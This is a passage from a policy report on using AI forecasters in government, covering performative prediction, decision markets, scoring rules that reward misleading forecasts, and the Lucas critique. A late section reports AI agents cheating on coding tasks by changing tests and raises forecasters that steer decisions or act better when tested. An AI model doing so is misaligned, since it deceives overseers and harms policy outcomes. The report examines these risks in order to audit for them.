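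A supplier may offer a model's stability as evidence of its quality, since stability is easy to check by retraining the model on data collected while it was in use and seeing whether it changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never give a reason to change them. Those data generally don't show how another model would have performed if the ministry had used it instead.

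Recent surveys show how far this theory is from practice. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no real-world dataset that records how outcomes respond to different deployed models. Researchers instead invent the reactions, sometimes adding them to real data. The basic theory also doesn't specify how long people take to react. Drivers adjust to a navigation app within hours, but loan applicants may take years to learn how a bank's model treats them. When reactions are slow and developers can learn only from real deployments, retraining could take impractically long, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution. For a wage subsidy that takes two years to work, the five rounds in the inflation table would take a decade.

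Fybish and Susnjak, who reviewed 84 works, offer a more practical tool. Their matrix helps users decide how much intervention a prediction needs, based on the strength of its influence and the seriousness of its consequences, but someone still has to estimate that strength.

### Accurate forecasts that do harm

Acting on a forecast may make things worse even if the forecast comes true. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospital models that predict death. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because of a high score, the patient dies and the prediction comes true, whether or not treatment would have worked. Similarly, a ministry could decide not to build a railway in a region because it is forecast to decline, and the region could then decline for lack of one.

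Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) that a medical model can, once deployed, harm a group of patients and still distinguish well between patients with good and bad outcomes. The usual check on a deployed model would therefore miss the harm. They also showed that a model well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions, because it hasn't changed the distribution of outcomes. The 6% inflation forecast, by contrast, was useful to the bank and became wrong for that reason.

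De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, conclude from years of work on government systems that officials should judge a model by its effects, compared with what the organisation does now. Some systems are meant to change the outcome they predict. American police forces, for example, have used models that flag officers at risk of misconduct or other serious incidents so that supervisors can step in, and a supervisor who succeeds makes the prediction false. Judging a system by its effects is a better way to decide whether to keep it than judging it by its accuracy, but it requires estimating what the system changed. Someone must also decide which effects are desirable, and De Unánue and Sobrino leave that to the people with a stake in the result.

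### How strongly forecasts move people

The best evidence that published forecasts change beliefs comes from randomised surveys. In *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations*, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber (2022) asked nearly 20,000 Americans what inflation they expected, then showed randomly chosen groups either the Federal Reserve's inflation forecast, its inflation target, its full policy statement or a news article about the statement. Learning the target changed expectations about as much as reading the whole statement did, and the news article had about half the effect. A single number can therefore move household expectations, though most of the effect faded within six months.

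These results probably overstate the effect of an ordinary publication, because the researchers gave the information to people who might never have looked for it. People who say their expectations have changed also may not change what they buy or the wages they ask for. A survey that informs a few thousand households can't show what would happen to prices if every household heard the same forecast.

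The evidence on professionals is more disputed. In *High-Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality* (2018), Nakamura and Steinsson measured how interest rates moved in the 30 minutes around Federal Reserve announcements. When rates rose unexpectedly, private forecasters raised their forecasts of economic growth, even though higher rates should slow it. Nakamura and Steinsson argued that the announcement reveals what the Federal Reserve believes about the economy, so forecasters take a surprise increase as good news.

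Bauer and Swanson offered a simpler explanation in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"* (2023). Good economic news before the announcement leads the Federal Reserve to raise rates and forecasters to raise their growth forecasts, so rates and forecasts rise together even if forecasters learn nothing from the announcement. Bauer and Swanson supported this with regressions that controlled for earlier news and with their own survey of the forecasters.

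Bauer and Swanson's explanation seems more likely for professionals, who see most of the same data as the central bank. If so, they would learn little from an AI forecast built from public statistics, but it could still influence households and small firms that don't follow the statistics. Auditors also can't assume that a ministry's forecast affected employers' hiring because the two changed in the same month, since both may be responding to the same news.

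### Measuring the effect

Randomising who sees the forecast, or when they see it, removes this ambiguity because the news is then the same on average for both groups. The comparison must include people who don't get the forecast at all. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that *Performative Prediction* compares deployed models with one another but not with having no model, so it can't define the effect of deploying one.

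A ministry could produce a forecast every quarter and publish it only in quarters chosen at random, keeping the others sealed with a date stamp. For a whole country this would take too long. Suppose that publication changes the employment rate by 0.2 points, and that the rate varies for other reasons with a standard deviation of 0.5 points a quarter. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number of quarters needed in each group is

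2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 ÷ 0.2)² = 98,

which makes 196 quarters, or 49 years.

Randomising who sees the forecast early is faster. The hypothetical ministry expects 40,000 jobs from subsidy A but worries that employers will put off hiring until the money arrives. It could tell 2,000 employers that the subsidy is coming, send a random half of them the forecast as well, and publish the forecast to everyone a month later. If the employers who saw it early post fewer vacancies during that month, the forecast is delaying hiring. Both groups must know about the subsidy, or the ministry would be measuring the effect of the announcement instead. The difference between the groups could still overstate the effect on total employment, because workers whom one employer doesn't hire may go to another.

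A forecast will often affect the outcome most through the officials who commissioned it. A committee can measure this effect by writing down its provisional decision before it opens the forecast and its final decision afterwards. This takes little effort and can start with the first forecast. Members may also change their minds because of the discussion itself, so the committee could discuss a random half of its cases without the forecast for comparison. It must then combine the change in its decision with an estimate of how the decision affects the outcome. If a forecast one point higher leads a central bank to raise interest rates by an extra half point, and that increase lowers inflation by 0.3 points, the response in the inflation formula is 0.3, well below the level at which retraining would fail.

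Some forecasts are unsuitable for these experiments. Withholding a flood warning from half a city would be indefensible, and releasing an inflation forecast to some investors before others would give them a trading advantage. For market-sensitive forecasts, the ministry can instead publish to everyone at once, at a random time within a window of a few weeks. Comparing prices and survey responses from just before and after publication would show the immediate reaction, but not the effect on employment two years later.

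Where no experiment is possible, an auditor can compare errors at different horizons, because people have much less time to respond to a forecast for next month than to one for two years ahead. Suppose a system is unbiased at one month, but its two-year warnings of high unemployment regularly prove too pessimistic, and the government usually acted on those warnings. The warnings may have prompted action that kept unemployment down. The system may also just be bad at forecasting two years ahead, so the auditor should check whether its warnings were also too pessimistic when the government received them and did nothing.

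## Asking for a forecast for each policy option and scoring it honestly

A forecaster predicting next year's inflation has to guess how the central bank will react to the forecast. The bank can remove that guesswork by asking for one forecast if it raises interest rates and another if it doesn't. Likewise, the pandemic example above had separate forecasts with and without social distancing, and the UN's climate panel projects global temperatures separately for several levels of pollution.

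The invented ministry already asks for one forecast for subsidy A and another for subsidy B. It may still mistake these forecasts for the effects of the subsidies, and a forecaster who is paid for accuracy may earn more by lying about one of the subsidies.

### When the feedback disappears

Boeken and colleagues proved that separate forecasts for each policy option are guaranteed to remove the feedback only if the forecasts affect the outcome solely through the government's choice and nothing else affects both the choice and the outcome.

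Publication can break this rule. Suppose a government asks how likely a bank run is with and without a deposit guarantee, and a newspaper prints the answers. Depositors will react to the printed figures before the government chooses. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank for which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct once readers had reacted. If that holds without a guarantee, the forecaster has three correct answers to choose from, and the choice affects whether the bank survives. The government can avoid this by keeping the forecasts confidential, but a central bank that publishes its forecasts as a matter of policy can't.

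A forecast can also still affect its own outcome if the options are vague. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of a professor who asks how much he would enjoy lunch at each of several restaurants without saying what he would order. A forecast that he won't enjoy one of them may lead him to order something cheap there, which makes the forecast true. Similarly, a gloomy forecast for subsidy A might lead the ministry to cut A's budget, and A would then create fewer jobs. The ministry should therefore state each option's budget, start date and eligibility rules before it asks for forecasts. This creates more options, but Hudson shows that a decision-maker can search them efficiently by comparing one half with the other and discarding a half each time. Ten rounds would reduce 1,024 versions of a subsidy to one.

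### What happens if the ministry picks A, and what A causes

A correct conditional forecast can still make the less effective policy look better, because of the reasons behind the government's choice. Suppose that without any subsidy, the employment rate would rise by 0.7 points in a recovery and otherwise stay the same. Subsidy A adds 0.3 points and subsidy B adds 0.6, whether or not there is a recovery. The ministry can see from tax records whether a recovery has begun. If it has, the ministry pays A, which is cheaper, and otherwise it pays B. An outside forecaster who knows this rule, but not whether a recovery has begun, will correctly forecast that the employment rate will rise by 1.0 point if the ministry pays A and by 0.6 points if it pays B.

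The same figures made A look better by 16,000 jobs at the start of this report, yet here B would always create 12,000 more jobs than A. The forecaster is right about what will happen if the ministry picks each subsidy, but the minister needs to know what each subsidy would cause. The distortion can be especially large for options that a government rarely picks. If a central bank would cut its interest rate to zero only in a crash, a forecast of output "if the rate goes to zero" is mostly a forecast of output in a crash.

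People have long debated this problem in decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. For each policy option, traders bet on an outcome such as employment, and the market refunds bets on the options the government doesn't choose. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) develops this into a form of government called futarchy. Voters would decide what counts as national welfare, elected representatives would oversee its measurement, and speculators would bet on which policies would raise it.

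The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that these markets reveal correlations rather than causes. Suppose traders think firing a company's chief executive would slightly raise its share price, but have heard a rumour that the chair wants to ruin him. If the chair fires him, the rumour is probably true, and she may then damage the company to destroy his wealth. Traders would therefore bet on a lower share price if he is fired, even though they think firing him would itself raise it.

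The problem can remain even if the market makes the decision itself. Dynomight's counterexample uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organisers will flip the coin with the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund all bets on the other coin. A trader should pay more for coin B than for coin A, because other traders may find out which kind of coin B it is. If it always lands heads, they will bid up its price and she will win. If it always lands tails, they will bid its price below coin A's and she will get her money back.

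Someone then ran this market with real traders, who at first priced coin B far above coin A, as Dynomight predicted. The organizer revealed the truth about coin B a day before the market closed, and the prices were right by the close.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the early prices were badly biased, but says such bias arises only if new information arrives after traders set the prices and before the decision. He proposes letting people with inside information trade, announcing the timing of a decision just before making it, or using prices conditional on a random decision.

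Hanson is probably right that a well-run market can avoid the problem. But a ministry may commission a forecast in spring, see new data over the summer and decide in the autumn, which is the sequence he warns against. Dynomight advises treating conditional prices like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to read sceptically, and that advice suits such a ministry better.

Hanson's remedies also work for an AI forecaster. The ministry can give it the same data the minister has, ask again just before the decision, and word the question as "Suppose a lottery had picked subsidy A". The wording helps only if the system can reason about causes. A model like BISTRO, which only extends historical correlations, would make the same mistake however the ministry worded the question.

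### How lying can earn a better score

Even if the ministry asks the right question, it has to give the forecaster a reason to answer truthfully. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. A government is choosing between a training scheme, which has a 50% chance of meeting its target, and an advice scheme, which has a 25% chance. The forecaster knows both figures. The government will run whichever scheme gets the higher forecast and pay the forecaster according to the Brier score for that scheme. The score has a minus sign in front so that a better score means a higher payment.

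If the forecaster is honest, the government runs the training scheme and her expected score is

−(0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.5²) = −0.25.

If she reports 20% for the training scheme and 25% for the advice scheme, the government runs the advice scheme and her expected score is

−(0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25²) ≈ −0.19.

The lie improves her score and halves the chance of success. Nobody will catch it, because the only forecast anyone can check is the 25% for the advice scheme, which is true. Across a hundred such decisions, about 25 schemes would meet their targets instead of 50, and her record would show excellent calibration.

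This happens because the expected Brier penalty for reporting p when the true chance is q is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster makes the first term zero by reporting the true chance for the scheme that the government runs. The second term measures how unpredictable that scheme is, and she can shrink it by steering the government to a more predictable one. If the chances were 90% and 50%, the better scheme would also be the more predictable one, and she would have no reason to lie. The danger is greatest when a government is choosing between an ambitious policy with an uncertain result and an alternative that will almost certainly fail.

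Decision markets can have the same fault. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in solar or wind power, whichever has the higher market forecast of making a profit. The forecasts are currently 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company will invest in wind, the market will cancel her solar bet and she will earn nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company will invest in solar, and she can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

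Othman and Sandholm studied a single forecaster advising a government that always takes the option with the best forecast. They proved that if a scoring rule treats all outcomes alike, so that nobody has to specify which ones the government prefers, it can't guarantee that the forecaster will be truthful about the best option and let the government choose it. Boeken and colleagues proved more broadly that ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee a truthful forecast even for the option the government picks, unless the government can assume something about how forecasts lead to choices.

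### What honesty costs

Every way around these results involves a trade-off. The table shows the forecaster's expected earnings under several payment methods, both when she reports honestly and when she reports 20% for the training scheme. The units differ between rows, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| How the government pays the forecaster | Honest report | Reports 20% for the training scheme |
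|---|---|---|
| Brier score for the scheme it runs | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| The same, but it runs the scheme with the lower forecast 10% of the time | −0.24 | −0.20 |
| The same lottery, with each score divided by the chance of running that scheme | −0.44 | −0.53 |
| One point if the scheme succeeds | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Estimated bias only, from repeated trials | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score minus that of an honest rival | 0 | −0.09 |

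**Random choice.** If the government chooses by lottery, it also has to divide each score by the chance that it would run that scheme, so that rare checks count for more. Otherwise a lie about the training scheme would carry little risk, because it would rarely come to light. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. Students will prepare for every question if he might mark any of them and gives more weight to those he is less likely to mark. Chen and colleagues proved that traders in a decision market have a strict incentive to be truthful about every option only if every option has some chance of being picked.

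With this method, the government must sometimes take the worse option. A 10% lottery reduces its chance of success from 50% to 47.5%. A 1% lottery would lower it by only a quarter of a percentage point, but the government would have to multiply the score for the unlikely scheme by 100, so the forecaster's pay would depend heavily on luck. Few ministers would accept even a 1% chance of a ruinous policy to get honest forecasts, so the method suits low-stakes, reversible choices.

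The lottery may be unnecessary if there are several forecasters who can't see one another's reports. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) models such forecasters, who can't be sure which option will win. Under certain technical conditions, this uncertainty makes honesty their best strategy, even though the decision-maker doesn't choose at random.

The government can instead pay the forecaster by results, giving her a stake in how well the chosen policy does, as a firm does when it pays a consultant in shares. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) shows that this makes an honest recommendation her best strategy. If the government also offers shares at a range of prices, she will buy until the price exceeds what she expects a share to be worth, which reveals how well she expects the policy to do. With several forecasters, the government must not let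 anyone bet against the policy, because a forecaster who profits from failure has a reason to give bad advice.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also proved that a government can't strictly reward honesty about anything beyond the recommendation and its expected value without giving the forecaster a reason to recommend a worse option. For example, if one scheme will certainly create 20,000 jobs and another is equally likely to create none or 40,000, a forecaster paid per job has no reason to tell the minister which scheme is the risky one. Boeken and colleagues found a partial solution for a government that knows its options differ in value by at least some minimum amount. It can add a bonus for accuracy that is too small for the forecaster to gain by recommending a worse option. But a government that already knows this much about its options may not need much help choosing between them.

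Paying by results also requires the government to reduce its aims to one number. A forecaster paid by the number of jobs will ignore wages, public debt and everything else that the number leaves out. An AI supplier may also have its own stake in the decision, for example if it would sell the software for running subsidy A. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), Craig Boutilier proposed compensating such experts for what they lose when the decision goes against them. To do that, the ministry would have to know how much the supplier stood to gain.

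**Scoring the bias alone.** Boeken and colleagues also suggest removing the part of the penalty that measures unpredictability, q(1 − q), so that the forecaster gains nothing by steering towards an easier question. The government doesn't know q, but it can estimate the remaining part if it observes several outcomes under the same option. For n yes-or-no outcomes, the estimate is

(share of successes − forecast)² − share × (1 − share) ÷ (n − 1).

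Suppose ten towns try the training scheme and six meet the target. A forecast of 50% gets an estimated penalty of 0.01 − 0.027 = −0.017, and a forecast of 80% gets 0.04 − 0.027 = 0.013. A single estimate can be negative, but the estimates are right on average.

This method needs at least two outcomes for each option that the government tries, and the towns must be alike enough for one probability to apply to all of them. It therefore can't be used for a national wage subsidy, which has only one outcome. The zeros in the table also show that the forecaster no longer gains by lying about the training scheme but doesn't lose anything either, so a forecaster with any other reason to favour the advice scheme could still lie.

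Hudson's solution is to hire two forecasters, pay each the difference between her own score and the other's, and have the government always believe the more optimistic of the two forecasts for each scheme. Suppose both report 20% for the training scheme, whose true chance is 50%, and a correct 25% for the advice scheme. The government runs the advice scheme and both earn zero. Either forecaster could instead report the true 50%, get the training scheme chosen and expect to win 0.09 points from the other. If one exaggerates and gives the advice scheme a 90% chance, the government will run it, and a rival who reports the true 25% can expect to win about 0.42 points. Neither can gain by steering the government towards a scheme whose outcome is easier to predict, because the rival's score improves by the same amount.

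Hudson proved that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition can reliably produce both the best choice and a truthful forecast for it. His proofs assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Two copies of one AI model would come close to having the same information, but they would also share its mistakes and both score zero when they were wrong. The government must also commit to a rule for combining conflicting forecasts, and a rule of believing the more optimistic one may be hard to defend after a few failures.

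Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained with ordinary scoring became more accurate about whichever action the simulated decision-maker took but less accurate across all eight actions, and the decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. With competitive scoring, both overall accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving. The simulation involved no real policy decisions, so it is evidence that the mathematics works in a computer program, but not that the method would work in government.

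### How far a forecaster would stray

In the two-scheme example, the forecaster has to understate the training scheme's chance by more than 25 points to change the decision. Oesterheld and colleagues studied the other kind of influence, in which the published forecast directly affects the outcome, and calculated how inaccurate a forecaster could be while maximising her expected score.

For a yes-or-no question scored with the Brier score, the best-scoring report differs from the true probability by at most half the strength of the forecast's influence. If raising the forecast by one point raises the true probability by 0.2 points, the report can be up to 10 points wrong. The gap is widest for forecasts near 0% or 100%. In the jobseeker example above, which had the same strength of influence, the best-scoring report was about 3 points too high.

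They also simulated 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the reported and true probabilities (the square root of the summed squared errors) was 0.10, and in a quarter of the cases it was more than 0.138. An error of that size could change a close decision, but the cases were invented, and the forecaster knew exactly how people would react.

For yes-or-no questions, the government can design a scoring rule that makes the error as small as it likes. But the rule has to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, so an expert might earn millions of dollars for precision near 67% and a few cents for precision near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error as small as the government likes.

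### Whether AI forecasters respond to scores

All these results concern a forecaster who wants a high score and can foresee how the government will react. They may not apply to an AI model, because it may not have such a goal.

The usual way of training language models supports the objection. A model learns to predict the next word of existing text and is penalised by the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule. Its predictions cannot change the text, which is already written. Developers who later retrain a forecasting model normally treat each new outcome as fixed too. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such retraining, if it converges, produces forecasts that come true rather than forecasts that exploit people's reactions. Hudson's simulated models learned to steer because he deliberately included the effect of their forecasts on the decision in the training signal.

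Hudson lists several other ways a model could come to steer decisions. It might plan ahead and compare possible answers by the score it expects from each. It might learn from historical questions to seek high scores, then be used in a ministry where its answers affect the results. Or developers might select models by their scores.

Selection is the most worrying of these for a ministry, because it doesn't require a model to have goals. Suppose two suppliers advise different regions about the training and advice schemes. The first supplier's model correctly forecasts 50% for training and 25% for advice. The second supplier's model underestimates training, forecasting 20%, but also gives 25% for advice. The first region runs the training scheme and its supplier's average score is −0.25, while the second runs the advice scheme and its supplier averages −0.19. A ministry that awards the national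 contract to the supplier with the better average will choose the model that underestimates training. Retraining the model won't correct the mistake, because a region that never runs the training scheme collects no data on it.

It is less clear whether models would also steer deliberately. AI agents have sometimes cheated on programming tasks by changing the tests their code was supposed to pass, so some models do pursue a score at the expense of the task. But a programming agent can see the test and get its result within minutes, while a policy forecaster would have to anticipate a minister's reaction and a score that may arrive two years later. An auditor therefore can't use the rate of cheating on programming tasks to estimate the rate in policy forecasts.

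The auditor can test for steering without waiting for any outcomes. She could write several hundred pairs of invented policies in which the more promising policy is also the less predictable one. For a random half of the pairs, she would tell the system that the ministry will adopt the policy with the higher forecast and that only that forecast will be scored. For the rest, she would say that a lottery will pick the policy and that the score will be adjusted for each policy's odds of being picked. These instructions contain no information about the policies, so an honest system's forecasts should be the same on average in both halves. If its forecasts for the less predictable policies are lower when it is told that the forecasts will decide the choice, it is probably steering.

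A system that detected the test might behave better than usual, so the auditor should make the invented policies look like the ministry's real files. She would also have to repeat the test whenever the supplier replaced the model.

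## Judging whether the model still holds once policy changes

A forecaster with every reason to be honest can still mislead a government if she learned how the economy works under the old policy and the new policy changes how it works. For example, employers who have only known permanent wage subsidies may respond differently to a subsidy that ends after a year. Economists have argued about this problem since the 1930s. Their arguments were about systems of equations, but they apply equally to an AI system that learns patterns from past data.

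### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that a model's success at short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can compare policies. He was criticising the large economic models of the time, whose users assumed that

next period's economy = F(this period's economy, policy, θ, chance).

F is the form of the equations, and θ is the set of numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To compare two policies, the users changed the policy, kept θ the same and ran the model again.

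Lucas objected that the model's parameters, θ, summarise people's decisions, which depend on their expectations. Those expectations depend partly on how the government usually behaves, so a government that starts behaving differently will change expectations, then decisions, and then θ. Comparing policies with θ held fixed would be valid only if people's expectations stayed the same whatever the government did.

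Lucas did not think the models forecast badly, but he noticed that forecasters ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often, and adjusted their forecasts to correct for recent errors. These habits were sensible, but nobody would have needed them if the models' parameters, θ, were fixed. They kept forecasts close to actual outcomes for the next few quarters, but they did not show what would happen under a different policy.

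One of Lucas's examples, an investment tax credit, resembles a wage subsidy. The credit lets firms deduct part of the cost of new equipment from their tax bills. The standard method treated any such credit as permanent. But governments often use these credits to bring investment forward in a slump, which works only if firms expect the credit to end. Lucas considered a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one. When the government switched it on, firms' desired stock of equipment rose about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. He expected the ratio to be smaller with more realistic delays in investment, but still large.

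Lucas thought economists could hope to forecast the effects of a policy if it followed a rule the public understood. He saw no prospect of forecasting the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions, even with future models. A ministry should therefore tell the forecaster when a subsidy will end, what would lead the government to renew it, and what employers will hear about it.

*Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) traces the argument to a 1938 memorandum by the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch. He complained that Jan Tinbergen's model of the business cycle had not found "autonomous" relationships, which continue to hold when other parts of the economy change. Economists now call these structural relationships. In 1953, Jacob Marschak also warned that policy could change the structure of the economy, but he thought few policies would.

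### A trade-off that disappears

The most famous application of the critique is to the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to be higher when unemployment is lower. Suppose that in an invented country

inflation = expected inflation + ½ × (5% − unemployment).

In a hypothetical economy, people have expected 2% inflation for decades and have usually been right. Inflation was 2% in years when unemployment was 5%, and 3% in the few years when unemployment was 3%. A model fitted to these data would forecast that the government can hold unemployment at 3% if it accepts one extra percentage point of inflation. The government tries this, and after the first year people begin to expect whatever inflation was the year before.

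| Year | Unemployment | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 3% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| 3 | 3% | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| 4 | 3% | 5% | 6% | 3% |
| 5 | 3% | 6% | 7% | 3% |

Inflation keeps rising as long as the government holds unemployment at 3%. If the government gives up after year 5, it needs five years of 7% unemployment to bring inflation back to 2%.

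The formula above is structural because it holds in every year of the table. The model learned a different relationship, inflation = 2% + ½ × (5% − unemployment), which fitted the old data equally well, so a backtest on those data would have been perfect. Expected inflation never changed in the old data, so no method could have learned its effect from them, however long the series.

Correcting the model for its latest error, as Lucas's forecasters did, would make it more accurate but wouldn't solve the problem. From year 2 onwards, its year-ahead forecasts would be 3%, 4%, 5% and 6%, always one percentage point too low. An auditor might accept errors of that size, but each year the model would still predict that inflation was about to stop rising.

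American inflation did rise steeply in the 1970s, to 12% in 1974 and over 14% in 1980, and unemployment rose too. But Goutsmedt and colleagues recount that economists who built the models Lucas attacked, such as Lawrence Klein, doubted that changes in people's behaviour were the main cause. Oil and food prices had also jumped. The example therefore shows how a forecast can fail when policy changes, but it doesn't show how much of the rise in inflation and unemployment came from changes in people's behaviour.

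Goodhart's law describes a related failure. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once the authorities use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Suppose job vacancies have always predicted employment, so the ministry starts to pay job centres for each vacancy they list. Staff list some jobs twice and leave others up after employers have filled them. An AI system that uses listed vacancies as an input then forecasts a boom, although employment hasn't risen. This can happen even if employers haven't changed their behaviour. An auditor should therefore check whether any of a system's inputs has become a target.

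### Models built on preferences and technology

Many economists responded to Lucas by trying to model the things that policy doesn't change. Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models start from what households want and what firms can produce, and use these to derive people's decisions. If the government changes its policy rule, the economist works out everyone's best response to the new rule instead of assuming that people will behave as they did before. In the invented country, such a model could forecast accelerating inflation before it had ever happened.

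This works only if preferences and technology don't change with policy, and if the model correctly describes the decisions people face and how they form expectations. Most DSGE models assume rational expectations, meaning that people's forecasts are right on average given what they know. Klein wanted economists to study how people actually form expectations instead. Many DSGE models also assume that a fixed share of firms change their prices each quarter. Critics doubt that this share would stay the same under a different policy. A firm that reviews its prices once a year at 2% inflation would probably do so more often at 20%.

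*Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 1999) tested the critique by comparing small models of the American economy, using data from 1966 to 1997. One model was backward-looking, with equations that used only past values of inflation, output and interest rates. The forward-looking models came from theories of optimising households and firms with rational expectations, so they should have been more stable when policy changed. The main test was whether the equations for inflation and output stayed the same after the third quarter of 1979, just before the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker changed how it fought inflation. A low p-value is evidence that they changed. The last column shows how closely each model, estimated only on data from before that date, predicted inflation after it.

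| Model | p-value for stable equations | Correlation of predicted and actual inflation after the break |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Forward-looking | below 0.001 | −0.90 |
| Forward-looking, with persistent shocks | 0.002 | 0.64 |

The models designed to survive a change in policy did worse than the one that should have been vulnerable. But a check for small samples raised the last p-value to 0.11, and when Estrella and Fuhrer searched for a break at any date, they found one in the backward-looking model too, in 1983. The forward-looking models were also much simpler than the DSGE models that central banks now use. Hurtado, however, writes in *DSGE models and the Lucas critique* that earlier research had already found parameters shifting after policy changes in DSGE models, because the models were misspecified. An auditor should therefore test a supplier's claim that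 a model is structural. Even a model that passes has been stable only across the policy changes covered by its data, and the next change may be larger.

### Statistical models and modest changes

In *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*, Sims (1982) defended the practice that Lucas had attacked. He argued that governments rarely choose a permanent new rule. They usually take one action at a time within a rule that changes slowly. Because the public has seen governments break promises, it learns about policy mainly from those actions.

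Sims compared predicting the effect of a policy change to predicting the effect of a tax on peanuts. The tax's effect depends on both supply and demand, but an analyst who knows how the price responded to earlier peanut taxes needn't estimate the two separately. Similarly, if past interest-rate increases lowered inflation partly by changing expectations, their measured effect already includes that part. Sims concluded that the Lucas critique was a "cautionary footnote" to such analysis. His argument holds only if the new action affects people's beliefs as similar actions did before. In *Monetary Policy Models*, he later recalled that many economists had taken the critique to mean that they had nothing useful to say about month-to-month decisions.

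To see how far Sims's defence stretches, Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, modelled an economy whose central bank switches at random between low and high money growth. The public can't see which regime it is in and has to infer this from what the bank does. A statistical model that assumes one regime will forecast well as long as the bank's actions don't convince people that the regime has changed. Leeper and Zha call such actions modest, and they measure modesty by

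effect of the planned surprises ÷ standard deviation of the effect of ordinary surprises,

where a surprise is a departure from the bank's usual behaviour. A result near 2 is a warning.

Suppose a bank's quarterly interest-rate surprises have a standard deviation of 0.25 points, and each has a lasting effect on output in proportion to its size. Over eight quarters, the total of ordinary surprises has a standard deviation of 0.25 × √8 = 0.71 points. A single half-point surprise scores 0.5 ÷ 0.71 = 0.7, which is modest. A 0.2-point surprise in every quarter adds up to 1.6 points and scores 1.6 ÷ 0.71 = 2.3, which is too large to count as modest. Leeper and Zha likewise found that small, persistent changes are more likely to make a statistical model unreliable than large, brief ones.

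They also found that many of the options the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest but large enough to matter. The measure relies on the data coming from a single regime and on the public judging the bank by its actions. It would miss a change whose announcement alone altered beliefs, such as a law abolishing the inflation target or a new wage subsidy.

### What past surprises can show about a new rule

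In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) proved that economists can sometimes work out the effects of a new policy rule from statistical evidence, without a full model of the economy. Their method combines past policy surprises so that people would expect the same path of policy as under the new rule.

Suppose that under a new rule, people would expect interest rates to be 1 point higher this year and 0.5 points higher next year. Economists have measured the effects of two kinds of past surprise:

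- a brief one, which raises rates by 1 point this year only and lowers this year's inflation by 0.2 points;
- a lasting one, which raises rates by 1 point in both years and lowers this year's inflation by 0.6 points, because people who expect expensive credit next year also spend less now.

Half of each gives the interest rate path that people would expect under the rule, so the rule should lower this year's inflation by 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 points. An older method would use only brief surprises, a full one this year and half of one next year. It would produce the same interest rates but forecast a fall of only 0.2 points in this year's inflation, because it assumes that nobody sees next year's increase coming. In practice the interest rate path also depends on inflation itself, so McKay and Wolf solve for both together.

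The proof rests on two assumptions. The first is that effects are proportional, so a surprise twice as large has twice the effect, whether the economy is booming or in recession. This makes the method suitable for judging different ways of responding to booms and slumps, but not a permanent change such as a new inflation target or the government's attempt to hold unemployment at 3%. The second is that people respond only to the path of policy they expect, not to the reasons for it. This assumption fails if people treat a rate increase as news about the economy, as Nakamura and Steinsson believed professional forecasters do.

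The method also needs a separate kind of policy surprise for every future period, and McKay and Wolf had only two kinds for American monetary policy. These let them closely approximate several alternative rules for responding to a fall in investment, but not a rule that fixed the interest rate. A ministry planning its first wage subsidy would have no past subsidy surprises to use.

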